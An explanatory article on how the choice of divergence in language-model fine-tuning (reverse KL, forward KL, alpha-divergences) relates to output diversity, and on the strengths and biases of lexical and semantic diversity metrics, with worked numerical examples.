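# Measuring output diversity and calibration when comparing fine-tuning divergences

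## What do the different divergences predict about a fine-tuned model?

Researchers measure output diversity and calibration when they compare ways of keeping a fine-tuned language model close to the model it started from. Diversity is how much the texts a model produces differ from one another. Calibration is how closely the probability a model gives to an answer matches how often such answers are right. Both can get worse during fine-tuning, and several papers attribute part of the loss to the divergence, a component of the training objective that measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

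A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer y to a prompt x. The model under training is the policy, written π(y), and the fixed model from which training starts is the reference model, π_ref(y); both depend on the prompt, which the formulas below leave out. A reward function r(y) gives each answer a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the score comes from a second model, which developers fit to people's choices between pairs of answers. For mathematics or code it can come from a program that checks whether the answer is correct. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

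expected reward − β · D(π, π_ref),

where the expectation runs over the policy's own answers, D is a divergence and β, the penalty strength, sets how much the divergence counts against the reward. Developers include the penalty because the reward is an imperfect stand-in for what people want. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls it "at best a proxy objective", which a model can over-optimise if nothing restrains it.

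The usual choice for D is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) argues that this choice tends to reduce the diversity of a model's answers and that other divergences balance diversity and reward differently. The reasoning behind this claim predates language models and depends on a condition that fine-tuning may or may not meet.

### The family of f-divergences

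The divergences under comparison belong to one family. An f-divergence between the policy π and another distribution q is

D_f(π, q) = Σ q(y) · f(π(y)/q(y)),

where the sum runs over all answers and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. If the two distributions agree everywhere, every ratio equals one and the divergence is zero. Each choice of f gives a different measure.

Three training methods recur in the comparisons. Wang and colleagues' f-DPO extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) introduced f-DPG, which trains a policy to approximate an explicit target distribution. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) adapted f-DPG to reasoning tasks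 as α-DPG. It uses the alpha-divergences, a family that runs between forward and reverse KL.

| Divergence | Formula | f(u), with u = π/q | α in f-DPO | α in α-DPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | Σ π log(π/q) | u log u | 0 | 1 |
| Forward KL | Σ q log(q/π) | −log u | 1 | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | Σ π log(π/m) + Σ q log(q/m), with m = (π+q)/2 | u log u − (u+1) log((u+1)/2) | none | none |
| Alpha-divergence, f-DPO numbering | (1 − Σ π^(1−α) q^α) / (α(1−α)) | (u^(1−α) − (1−α)u − α) / (α(α−1)) | between 0 and 1 | 1 minus the f-DPO value |

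The last two columns run in opposite directions, so α = 0.3 is nearer to reverse KL in f-DPO but nearer to forward KL in α-DPG. Only α = 0.5 means the same thing in both. Before either method existed, Minka (2005) warned in *Divergence measures and message passing* that authors parameterize this family of divergences differently, and that replacing α with 1 − α swaps the two distributions.

The usual definition of the Jensen–Shannon divergence halves each of its two sums, but the function f that both Wang and colleagues and Go and colleagues list gives the sums unhalved. A β of 0.1 on their scale therefore equals a β of 0.2 on the usual one.

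### Mode-seeking and mode-covering

A mode is a distinct kind of answer to which a distribution gives substantial probability. On a graph of a continuous distribution, it is a peak. *Variational objectives and KL Divergence*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, compares two ways of fitting a single bell curve to a target distribution with two well-separated peaks. Minimising forward KL gives the curve the same mean and variance as the target, so it sits between the peaks, with most of its mass on values that are very improbable under the target. Minimising reverse KL usually puts the curve on one peak and leaves out the other. Forward KL is therefore called mode-covering, and reverse KL is called mode-seeking.

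The contrast comes from how each sum weights its terms. Forward KL sums q·log(q/π), which goes to infinity where the target q is positive and the policy's probability π falls to zero. Reverse KL sums π·log(π/q), which is zero wherever π is zero. A policy that drops a mode still has a positive reverse KL, because probabilities sum to one and the mass that leaves that mode must land on another, where the policy then exceeds the target. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on image-generating diffusion models, therefore goes too far when it concludes that a policy can collapse to a single mode "without penalty" under reverse KL. If the policy drops a region that holds a share a of the target, reverse KL is at least −log(1 − a), which is 0.69 for half of the target, 0.11 for a tenth and 0.01 for a hundredth.

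Reverse KL therefore gives a lost mode a finite penalty, which is small if the mode is small. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) gives a lower bound for forward KL. If a region has probability a under the target and b under the model, the divergence is at least a·log(a/b) + (1−a)·log((1−a)/(1−b)). For example, if the target has two equal modes, and the model gives the second a probability of 1 per cent but matches the target within each mode, forward KL is 1.61 and reverse KL is 0.64. If the model's probability for the second mode falls to one in a million, forward KL rises to 6.2, while reverse KL levels off at 0.69.

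One of Minka's examples is closer to text because its outcomes are discrete. Two yes-or-no variables always agree, with probability 1/4 that both are "no" and 3/4 that both are "yes". The approximation has to treat them as independent. Under forward KL, the best fit covers both outcomes, with probability 9/16 on double yes and 1/16 on double no, but it puts the remaining 3/8 on mixed combinations that never occur in the target. For a language model, those combinations would be answers that nobody wants. Under reverse KL, the best fit puts all the probability on double yes. The same happens for every alpha-divergence from reverse KL up to and including the midpoint, so an intermediate α need not produce an intermediate result.

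In each of these examples, the approximation cannot represent the target. One bell curve cannot have two peaks, and independent variables cannot always agree. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) repeated the two-peaked exercise with a distribution that has a separate adjustable probability for each outcome. Minimizing either forward or reverse KL then recovered both peaks.

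Whether a language model meets this condition is debatable. The case for a restricted model is clearest in distillation, where a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) reproduces the two-peaked picture for a student "with limited capacity", and *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (2026) limits its warning that forward KL may settle between modes to students less expressive than their teachers. In ordinary fine-tuning, the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, with the same size and architecture, and GX-Chen and colleagues count such foundation models as flexible distributions. However, one set of weights has to serve every prompt, and training stops after a limited number of steps, so a policy may fall well short of a target that it could in principle represent. Relatedly, Wang and colleagues expect different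 divergences to give different solutions "especially when the model is under-specified".

### A penalty, or a distance to a target

In RLHF and f-DPO the divergence is a penalty that measures departure from the reference model. The policy is not meant to match that model, since the reward favours some of its answers over others, and each divergence has its own optimum even for a policy of unlimited flexibility. Under a reverse-KL penalty the optimum is

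π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the reference model tilted towards reward. For a forward-KL penalty GX-Chen and colleagues derive

π*(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

with a constant Λ, larger than the highest reward, that does the same job as Z. An answer's probability thus falls exponentially with its shortfall in reward under reverse KL, and only as a reciprocal under forward KL.

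Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers with rewards of 1 and 0, and β is 0.1. The optimal policy gives the worse answer a probability of 0.005 per cent under reverse KL and 4.8 per cent under forward KL. Forward KL therefore preserves more of the worse answer's probability here, even with no limit on the policy's capacity. But reverse KL with β at about 0.33 also gives 4.8 per cent, so at least in this case, changing the penalty strength can have the same effect as changing the divergence.

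In f-DPG and α-DPG, the divergence measures the policy's distance from a fixed target distribution, which the experimenters specify before training. One of Go and colleagues' targets is the original model's distribution with every text that breaks a rule removed. Kruszewski and colleagues remove the base model's incorrect answers and keep the correct ones in their original proportions. If the policy can represent such a target exactly, every divergence reaches its minimum of zero at the same policy. According to Go and colleagues, the choice of divergence might still matter because the network may be unable to represent the target, and because gradient descent may find good solutions more easily with some divergences. The textbook argument applies directly in this setting.

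For reverse KL the penalty and the distance turn out to be the same thing. Writing π* for the tilted optimum above,

KL(π‖π*) = KL(π‖π_ref) − (expected reward)/β + log Z.

The last term does not depend on the policy, so maximising reward under a reverse-KL penalty is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL to π*. But GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the gradient of the reward with a forward-KL penalty is not the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target. Calling that penalty mode-covering therefore needs a separate argument. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) argues that the penalty grows when the policy gives too little probability to regions that the reference model supports. This is correct, but those regions include the reference model's bad answers as well as its good ones.

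Researchers disagree about why RLHF and related methods lose diversity. Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss to reverse KL. They show that with a pass-or-fail reward, the tilted optimum approaches the filtered base model as β shrinks. That distribution keeps all of the base model's variety among correct answers, but the reward term increasingly dominates the gradient, and the policy concentrates on a few modes. GX-Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to the optimum itself. Equally rewarded answers keep the proportions they had in the reference model, so a lopsided reference gives a lopsided optimum under either KL. The two groups agree on the mathematics, but Kruszewski and colleagues judge diversity against the variety the base model already had, while GX-Chen and colleagues judge it by whether every high-reward answer has high probability.

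GX-Chen and colleagues first wrote that coverage depends mainly on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities rather than on the type of KL. The later conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* gives the type of KL more weight, listing it with the other three as jointly defining the target. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes mode collapse to the maximisation of expected reward, which the KL term opposes.

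### Entropy

The score closest to this theory is Shannon entropy,

H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y).

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability, and log N when N answers are equally likely. Nobody can sum over every possible text, so researchers estimate entropy by sampling answers from the policy and averaging their negative log-probabilities under the same policy. The estimate is unbiased only if the sampler leaves the policy's probabilities unchanged.

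The negative log-probability of an answer is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of its tokens, the words or word pieces that the model produces one at a time. Entropy therefore tends to grow with length. If each token adds 1 on average, 20-token answers have an entropy of about 20 and 200-token answers about 200, even if the longer ones only repeat the same points. Dividing by the number of tokens removes most of this effect, but the result measures the average uncertainty per token instead.

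Entropy is also a component of reverse KL. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the identity

−KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log π_ref(y),

which means that a reverse-KL penalty contains a bonus for spreading out, together with a term that favours answers the reference model finds probable. *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* makes the same split token by token. The supposedly narrowing divergence thus has an explicit pressure towards variety built into it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* goes on to argue that the optimum gives every answer a non-zero probability, provided that the reference model does, and so cannot collapse. As a guarantee of diversity this is weak. The worse answer in the two-answer case above has a non-zero probability under reverse KL, and would turn up about once in 22,000 samples.

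### From a divergence to a score

Several steps separate a divergence from a diversity score. The divergence, the reward, the reference model and β together determine an optimal policy. Training produces a policy that may differ from this optimum. A sampler then draws texts from the trained policy, and a formula computes the diversity score from those texts. A difference between two divergences can appear or disappear at any of these steps.

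An answer with a lower reward can almost disappear at the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with β at 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one of two equally probable reference answers more than 10^43 times as likely as the other under reverse KL. If those are the only two answers, the forward-KL formula gives the weaker one a probability of about half a per cent. Despite this large theoretical difference, nearly nine in ten samples of 25 answers would not contain the weaker one even under forward KL.

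Some of the behaviour of a policy trained "with forward KL" may come from adjustments to the training method rather than from the divergence itself. When Wang and colleagues put forward-KL or Jensen–Shannon penalties into the reward of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, training became unstable because those penalties vary over a much wider range than reverse KL. They therefore had to treat the penalty as a separate loss. In α-DPG, Kruszewski and colleagues cap the training signal because a few answers can otherwise dominate it near the forward-KL end.

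The sampler's most important setting is temperature. A temperature T raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. If two tokens have probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, the second has 2.5 per cent at a temperature of 0.6 and 17 per cent at 1.4. Many experiments add nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold. A threshold of 95 per cent, applied after the temperature, keeps the second token at 1.0 and removes it at 0.6. Wang and colleagues sampled with that threshold at temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4. Two policies that differ mainly in their less probable tokens can look alike at 0.6 and quite different at 1.4.

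Wang and colleagues found the lowest entropy under reverse KL and the highest under forward KL, and they attribute the lowest value to mode-seeking. But entropy also depends on other factors, so the same order could appear if the forward-KL policies wrote longer answers, or if the same β held them closer to the reference model.

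## What do distinct n-grams and self-BLEU count, and what do they miss?

Lexical diversity scores need only the text, so they work on the output of any model, whereas estimating entropy requires the probabilities that a policy assigned to its own answers. The scores count how often the same n-grams recur. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so a unigram is one word and a bigram is two. The scores don't measure what the words mean.

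### Distinct-n

The simplest of these scores is

distinct-n = (number of different n-grams) / (total number of n-grams).

Distinct-n equals 1 when no n-gram repeats and falls towards 0 as repetition grows. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, introduced distinct-1 and distinct-2 to measure a fault in conversation models of the time, which replied "I don't know" to almost anything. The phrase occurred in only 0.45 per cent of the sentences in their film-subtitle training data, yet it was the model's most probable reply to "What are you doing?", "what is your name" and "How old are you?" On Twitter conversations, their baseline model scored 0.023 on distinct-1 and 0.107 on distinct-2. When they reranked its candidate replies by how well each predicted the original message, the scores rose to 0.051 and 0.270.

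Li and colleagues divided the numbers of distinct unigrams and distinct bigrams by the total number of words, whereas later authors usually divide the number of distinct bigrams by the total number of bigrams. A seven-word sentence has only six bigrams, so the original convention gives lower distinct-2 values, especially for short texts.

### Self-BLEU

BLEU is a machine-translation score that compares a candidate text with one or more reference texts. For each n, it computes a precision pₙ, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference. A repeated n-gram counts at most as many times as it appears in the reference that contains it most often. BLEU-N is the geometric mean of p₁ to p_N, multiplied by a brevity penalty. If the candidate's length c is less than the length r of the reference closest to it in length, the penalty is exp(1 − r/c), and otherwise it is 1.

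Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, a platform for testing text generators, applied BLEU to a model's own output. Each text in turn is the candidate and all the others are its references. *Story Generation from Visual Inputs* (2024) writes the result as

self-BLEU = (1/N) Σ BLEU(sᵢ, S \ {sᵢ}),

where S is the set of N texts and S \ {sᵢ} is the set without text sᵢ. High self-BLEU means low diversity, so it runs in the opposite direction to distinct-n.

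### Two sets of sentences

Two sets of three seven-word sentences show how the scores treat wording and meaning. The paraphrases are "the drug is always safe for children", "kids can take the medicine without danger" and "it does no harm to young patients". The contradictions are "the drug is always safe for children", "the drug is rarely safe for children" and "the drug is never safe for children".

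The paraphrases contain 21 words, and only "the" occurs twice, so distinct-1 is 20/21. All 18 bigrams are distinct. The contradictions also contain 21 words, but six words recur in every sentence and only "always", "rarely" and "never" differ, so there are nine distinct words. Ten of their 18 bigrams are distinct.

Each contradiction shares six of its seven words and four of its six bigrams with the other sentences. The brevity penalty is 1 because the lengths are equal, so the self-BLEU-2 score is √(6/7 × 4/6) = 0.76. The paraphrases share no bigrams with one another, so their bigram precision, p₂, is zero and so is their score.

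| Score | Paraphrases | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 (higher = more varied) | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Distinct-2 (higher = more varied) | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Self-BLEU-2 (lower = more varied) | 0 | 0.76 |
| Self-BLEU-3 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Self-BLEU-4, unsmoothed | 0 | 0 |
| Self-BLEU-4, add-one smoothing | 0.11 | 0.50 |

In almost every row, the paraphrases score as far more varied than the contradictions, although the paraphrases all give the same advice and the contradictions give three incompatible answers. Li and colleagues met this problem in practice when they added a technique that favours replies with little overlap. Lexical diversity rose but semantic diversity did not. The model could now produce "I haven't a clue" as well as "I don't know". Scores based on meaning are meant to address this problem.

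### Settings that move self-BLEU

The last two rows of the table show how much self-BLEU depends on the implementation. Every four-word sequence in the contradictions includes the adverb that changes, so p₄ is zero. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so the contradictions score the same as the paraphrases even though they are nearly identical to each other. Smoothing prevents this by adjusting the counts. One method adds one to both the number of matches and the total for every n above 1, which gives the contradictions 0.50. Another replaces a zero count with 0.1, which gives 0.27.

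Tokenisation, the rule for splitting text into units, can have an equally large effect. If the full stop at the end of each sentence counts as a token, "safe for children ." becomes a four-token sequence that all three contradictions share. This raises their unsmoothed self-BLEU-4 from 0 to 0.50 without any change in wording.

Raising the n-gram order lowers self-BLEU, because long sequences match less often. Zhu and colleagues trained several generators on image captions, and self-BLEU for the one trained with ordinary maximum likelihood fell from 0.916 with bigrams to 0.408 with sequences of up to five words. The order can also change which model looks more varied. TextGAN appeared more varied than LeakGAN on self-BLEU-2 (0.942 against 0.966), less varied on self-BLEU-3 (0.931 against 0.913), and more varied again on self-BLEU-4 and self-BLEU-5.

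Adding texts tends to raise self-BLEU, since each text is then compared with more references that might contain the same phrases. If a phrase has a 1 per cent chance of appearing in any given text, it has an 8.6 per cent chance of appearing in at least one of nine references, and an almost 100 per cent chance with 999. Self-BLEU over ten answers to one prompt is therefore not comparable with self-BLEU over a thousand texts. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) notes that Zhu and colleagues did not make clear how many sentences they used, and uses 1,000. Some researchers instead compute BLEU for each pair of texts and average the results, which removes the systematic effect of set size but gives lower values.

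Self-BLEU depends on text length. Longer references contain more n-grams, which makes matches more likely, and the brevity penalty lowers the scores of answers shorter than their references. For example, the penalty multiplies the score of a five-word answer among ten-word ones by 0.37, even if every word of it appears in another answer.

### Length bias in distinct-n

Distinct-n has a more serious problem with length, because its denominator grows with every word while its numerator grows only with new ones. Suppose a source draws words independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of V = 1,000. Any one draw misses a particular word with probability 999/1,000, so that word is still absent after C draws with probability (999/1,000)^C. The expected number of different words is therefore

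E[N] = V · [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C].

| Words drawn, C | Expected different words | Expected distinct-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 |

The source is the same in every row. A policy will usually score lower on distinct-n simply because it writes longer answers or because the experimenter pools more samples from it. Total entropy tends to be higher for longer answers, so the two scores can disagree about policies that differ mainly in how much they write.

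Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, proposed dividing by the expected count instead of the total:

EAD = N / (V · [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]).

This is the expectation-adjusted distinct score. The uniform source above scores about 1 at every length. But in real text, a few words are very common and most are rare. Liu and colleagues used the uniform case because the true expectation is too hard to compute. They hypothesised that the expected count for real text grows roughly in proportion to the expected count for uniform text.

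When the hypothesis fails, some of the length bias returns. Take a source that uses only 100 of the 1,000 words in the vocabulary, each equally often. For texts of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 words, its expected distinct-1 is 0.63, 0.10 and 0.01, and its EAD is about 0.67, 0.16 and 0.10. EAD falls more slowly than distinct-1 but still falls, and for very long texts it approaches the share of the vocabulary that the source uses. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) calls EAD a "robust, length-independent measure", which is more than Liu and colleagues claim. They found that EAD declined with length on Twitter text, and advise checking its behaviour on the training data before using it.

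EAD's correction for length also depends on the choice of V. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses the size of the model's tokenizer vocabulary, averages the score over n-grams of one to five tokens and caps the result at 1. Recent vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens, and with a V that large, EAD barely corrects for length in a small set of answers. If V is 128,000 and the answers contain 2,000 tokens in all, the expected number of different tokens is 1,984, so EAD differs from distinct-1 by less than 1 per cent. The cap is necessary because a text with no repetition contains more different n-grams than expected from a random draw, which pushes the raw score above 1.

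Liu and colleagues checked EAD against human judgement by asking crowdworkers to rate the diversity of groups of 15 replies from ten dialogue systems. On the DailyDialog dataset, the Spearman correlation with the ratings was 0.42 for distinct-1 and 0.62 for EAD. On film subtitles, it was 0.62 for distinct-1 and 0.65 for EAD. Two DailyDialog systems tied on distinct-1 at 2.35 per cent, but EAD and the raters both scored the one with longer replies as more diverse. The evidence is limited to ten systems whose average replies were all between 8 and 12 words long, so we can infer little from it about policies whose answers differ in length by hundreds of words.

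### Compression ratio

A file-compression program offers another way to measure repetition. The experimenter joins all the texts into one file, compresses it with a program such as gzip and calculates

compression ratio = original size / compressed size.

Gzip replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to its earlier occurrence, so repetitive text shrinks more and has a higher compression ratio. The method is fast and captures repeats of any length, without requiring a choice of n. However, gzip searches back only 32 kilobytes, or about 5,000 English words. It can miss repeats that are farther apart, so the order of the texts can affect the score.

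*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (Shaib, Barrow and colleagues, 2024) compares compression ratio with other scores on summaries that six language models wrote for 500 articles from each of two news datasets. Compression ratio correlated moderately to strongly with most n-gram scores, but only weakly with self-BLEU and an embedding-based similarity score. The paper also measures each score's correlation with total word count and whether the score gave similar results on the two datasets.

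| Score | Strength of correlation with total words | Correlation between datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition of four-word sequences across texts | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Compression ratio | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Distinct-n summed over n = 1 to 4 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Moving-average type–token ratio | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.24 | 0.99 |

Distinct-1 is also called the type–token ratio, and the moving-average version is its mean over fixed-size windows. Self-BLEU's correlations, which look best in both columns, depend heavily on two of the six models. Mistral and StableBeluga scored between 0.036 and 0.047 on both datasets, while the other four models scored almost zero.

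A correlation with length across six models does not prove bias either, since the model that writes most may also be the most repetitive. Shaib and colleagues therefore cut all the texts for each article to the length of the shortest. On one dataset, StableLM's summaries averaged 133 words and GPT-4's 55. Cutting them lowered StableLM's compression ratio from 2.72 to 2.39 and GPT-4's from 2.36 to 2.29. This removed more than two-thirds of the gap, but StableLM remained more repetitive. The original news articles looked more repetitive than GPT-4's summaries at full length, with a ratio of 2.62, but slightly less repetitive after the cut, at 2.27.

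Cutting texts also discards any repetition near the end of a long answer, and adding a new model can require recalculating every score. Some comparisons are safe without cutting. On the other dataset, FLAN-T5's summaries were the shortest, averaging 21 words, but scored as less varied than GPT-4's 62-word summaries, with a compression ratio of 2.67 against 2.39. Length bias would have favoured FLAN-T5, so it cannot explain this result.

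### When training rewards brevity

Length bias can also affect training if developers use a diversity score to choose the examples. In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) asked two language models to write short stories containing three given words, then to redraft each story with less repetition. This gave 200,000 pairs of stories per model, and the redrafts were on average 0.7 words shorter. The researchers then applied the selection rule of an existing method, DivPO, which selects pairs in which the preferred text has much higher entropy. In the 3,000 pairs they kept, the preferred stories averaged 49.9 words shorter than the rejected ones. Their own method required the two lengths to be within five words, which reduced the average difference to 1.4 words.

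Models trained on the length-matched pairs usually gave more varied output. When the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B for 100 invented people, 33 per cent of the home cities were distinct before training, 31 per cent after DivPO and 42 per cent after the length-matched method. For Olmo-2-7B, however, the figure fell from 31 to 27 per cent. The models also began to write longer stories, even though the training pairs had nearly equal lengths.

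To evaluate those longer stories, the researchers built a lookup table from 800,000 stories grouped by word count. They ranked each new story from 0 to 9 by comparing its diversity score with those of stories of the same length. This avoids EAD's assumption about word frequencies, but it requires a large collection of comparable texts for every task.

### A target length

A simpler correction appears in Deshpande, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), *A Penalty Goes a Long Way*. Their penalty-adjusted type–token ratio, PATTR, is

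PATTR = (number of different words) / (L + |L − L_T|),

where L is the length of the text and L_T is a target length that the user chooses. Seven models each wrote 12,000 video scripts in response to systematically varied instructions. The researchers took ten scripts on the same topic, picked the one that a score rated most diverse, and checked whether it fell in the shortest quarter. A score indifferent to length would pick such a script roughly 25 to 30 per cent of the time.

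| Score | OLMo-2-13B | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-3-medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression ratio, first 128 words | 67% | 37% | 44% |
| Moving-average type–token ratio, 32-word windows | 38% | 20% | 43% |
| PATTR, target 200 words | 29% | 65% | 90% |
| PATTR, target 400 words | 0.6% | 0.6% | 21% |
| PATTR, target 600 words | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2% |

The compression ratio favoured short scripts even though it covered only the first 128 words of each. PATTR still depended on length, but the user could choose the direction of the dependence by setting the target length. For a text whose length L is below the target L_T, the denominator L + |L − L_T| equals L_T, so every additional new word raises the score. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between PATTR and length was −0.42 with a target of 100 words, 0.03 with 275 and 0.91 with 400.

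This is reasonable for someone who wants 400-word scripts, but risky when comparing divergences. Suppose one policy writes a 200-word answer with 120 distinct words, and another a 400-word answer with 200. With a target of 200 words, PATTR is 0.60 for the shorter answer and 0.33 for the longer one. With a target of 400, it is 0.30 for the shorter answer and 0.50 for the longer one. Which policy looks more diverse therefore depends on the target the experimenter chooses.

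PATTR, like the lookup table of story lengths, scores each text separately. It measures repetition within an answer rather than differences between answers. A policy that returned the same richly worded answer 25 times would score high every time.

### Gibberish

Text that does not repeat itself does well on all of these scores, whether or not it makes sense. In the calculation above, 100 words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 1,000 have an expected distinct-1 of 0.95. Their EAD is about 1, because random drawing is EAD's standard of full diversity. Random word strings also share very few longer sequences, so their self-BLEU is low, and they contain few repeated phrases for gzip to replace.

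Milder versions of this problem occur in real systems. *Condition-Transforming Variational AutoEncoder for Conversation Response Generation* (2019) reports that the least fluent models in its comparison produced more varied n-grams than the proposed model, and suggests that poor fluency may be the reason. Li and colleagues subtracted a language model's log-probability from each reply's score to discourage dull replies. This also penalised fluent replies and led the system to select ungrammatical ones, so they applied the penalty only to the first few words.

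A comparison of divergences is open to the same error. Raising the sampling temperature usually raises distinct-n and lowers self-BLEU, even when the answers get worse. Any bad answers that a forward-KL penalty preserves count towards lexical diversity as much as good ones do. A quality score alone has the opposite weakness. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* points out that a generator that only repeats one sentence from its training corpus gets a BLEU score of 100 per cent against that corpus.

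## How is variety of meaning measured, and do the measures agree?

To score variety of meaning, researchers must determine whether two answers mean the same thing. They usually use another model for this, so the score depends on which differences that model detects.

### Distance between embeddings

An encoder is a model that turns a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and its training pushes texts with similar meanings towards similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For K answers to one prompt, the usual score is the average cosine distance,

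D = 1 − [2/(K(K−1))] · Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of answers. Three answers whose pairs have cosines of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 score 0.4.

The choice of encoder determines which differences count. Answers to the same prompt share a topic, so an encoder that responds mainly to topic will place them close together even if they disagree. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* gives an example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the researchers stopped a reasoning model from reasoning before it answered, its accuracy fell from 93 to 75 per cent. The average distance between its answers barely changed, from 0.051 to 0.052, although a score based on contradictions rose. The paper's explanation is that the model now gave a variety of wrong answers. The encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, evidently places solutions close together when they differ mainly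 in a few numbers. By default, it also ignores everything after the first 384 word pieces, so it would compare two long stories only by their openings.

### Entailment and contradiction

A natural language inference (NLI) model takes two sentences and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of answers, the experimenter subtracts the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment, in both directions, and averages the two results to get a similarity s. The diversity score is

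D_NLI = 1 − (average of s over all pairs).

It is 0 if all the answers entail one another, 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they all contradict one another.

This reverses the lexical ranking of the sentences about the children's medicine. Suppose the model gives each pair of contradictory sentences ("always safe", "rarely safe", "never safe") a 95 per cent probability of contradiction and a 1 per cent probability of entailment. That set scores 1.94. If the model gives each pair of paraphrases a 2 per cent probability of contradiction and a 90 per cent probability of entailment, the paraphrases score 0.12.

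This score treats disagreement as more diverse than a change of subject. Ten unrelated story ideas score about 1, and a model that alternates between "yes" and "no" can score higher. Longer answers are also harder to score, because NLI models are trained on single sentences. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* handles this by comparing the first sentences of two answers, then the second sentences, and so on. Two answers that make the same points in a different order can therefore look unrelated.

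### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2023) proposed the Vendi score as an effective number of different items in a set. The experimenter puts the similarities between all K answers into a K × K table, divides every entry by K and finds the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_K of the result. These are non-negative and sum to one, so they can be treated like probabilities:

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

If four answers form two pairs of identical answers, with a cosine of 1 within each pair and 0 between pairs, the eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, and the score is exp(log 2) = 2. Their average cosine distance is 0.67, because four of the six pairwise distances are 1 and the other two are 0. Four answers that are all 0.67 apart have the same average distance, but their eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6.

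| Four answers | Average cosine distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 1 |
| Two identical pairs, unrelated to each other | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| Every pair 0.67 apart | 0.67 | 3.5 |
| All unrelated | 1 | 4 |

The Vendi score thus registers clustering, which the average distance misses, but it does not count modes in the ordinary sense. Sixteen answers that are all 0.2 apart, with no clusters, have a Vendi score of 2.7. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports an average distance of about 0.20 and a Vendi score of 2.6 for stories by its fully trained models, and calls the score the number of effective modes. Nearly the same figures would arise if each model had written 16 mildly different, unclustered stories.

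The user also has to supply the similarities. If they come from an encoder, as they usually do, the Vendi score misses any differences the encoder does not capture. According to the paper, agreement between its Vendi and embedding scores is not independent confirmation.

### Sorting answers into groups

Variety can also be measured by sorting the answers into groups with the same meaning and counting the groups. NoveltyBench (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a test of variety in language models, calls this count Distinct. Semantic entropy also takes the groups' sizes into account, so an answer that appears only once adds little to it, even though it adds a full group to the count. In its usual form, two answers belong to the same group if an NLI model classifies each as entailing the other, and the score is the Shannon entropy of the groups' shares. Ten answers split 8–1–1 and ten split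 4–3–3 both form three groups, but their entropies are 0.64 and 1.09.

Grouping requires a yes-or-no decision on every pair of outputs. This works well for short factual answers and less well for stories. A story about a lost dog may count as equivalent to one about a lost dog that turns out to be a ghost, and that story may count as equivalent to a general ghost story, although the first and third have little in common. The number of groups then depends on the order in which the program compares the stories.

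NoveltyBench uses a classifier, trained by its developers, to decide whether two answers are functionally equivalent. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, put the classifier's accuracy at 79 per cent. Ten answers make 45 pairs, so at that rate the classifier would misjudge about nine pairs. Khoriaty et al. also doubt that a high correlation with such labels would validate a new score, since it might only mean that two models agree.

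### Conditional surprise

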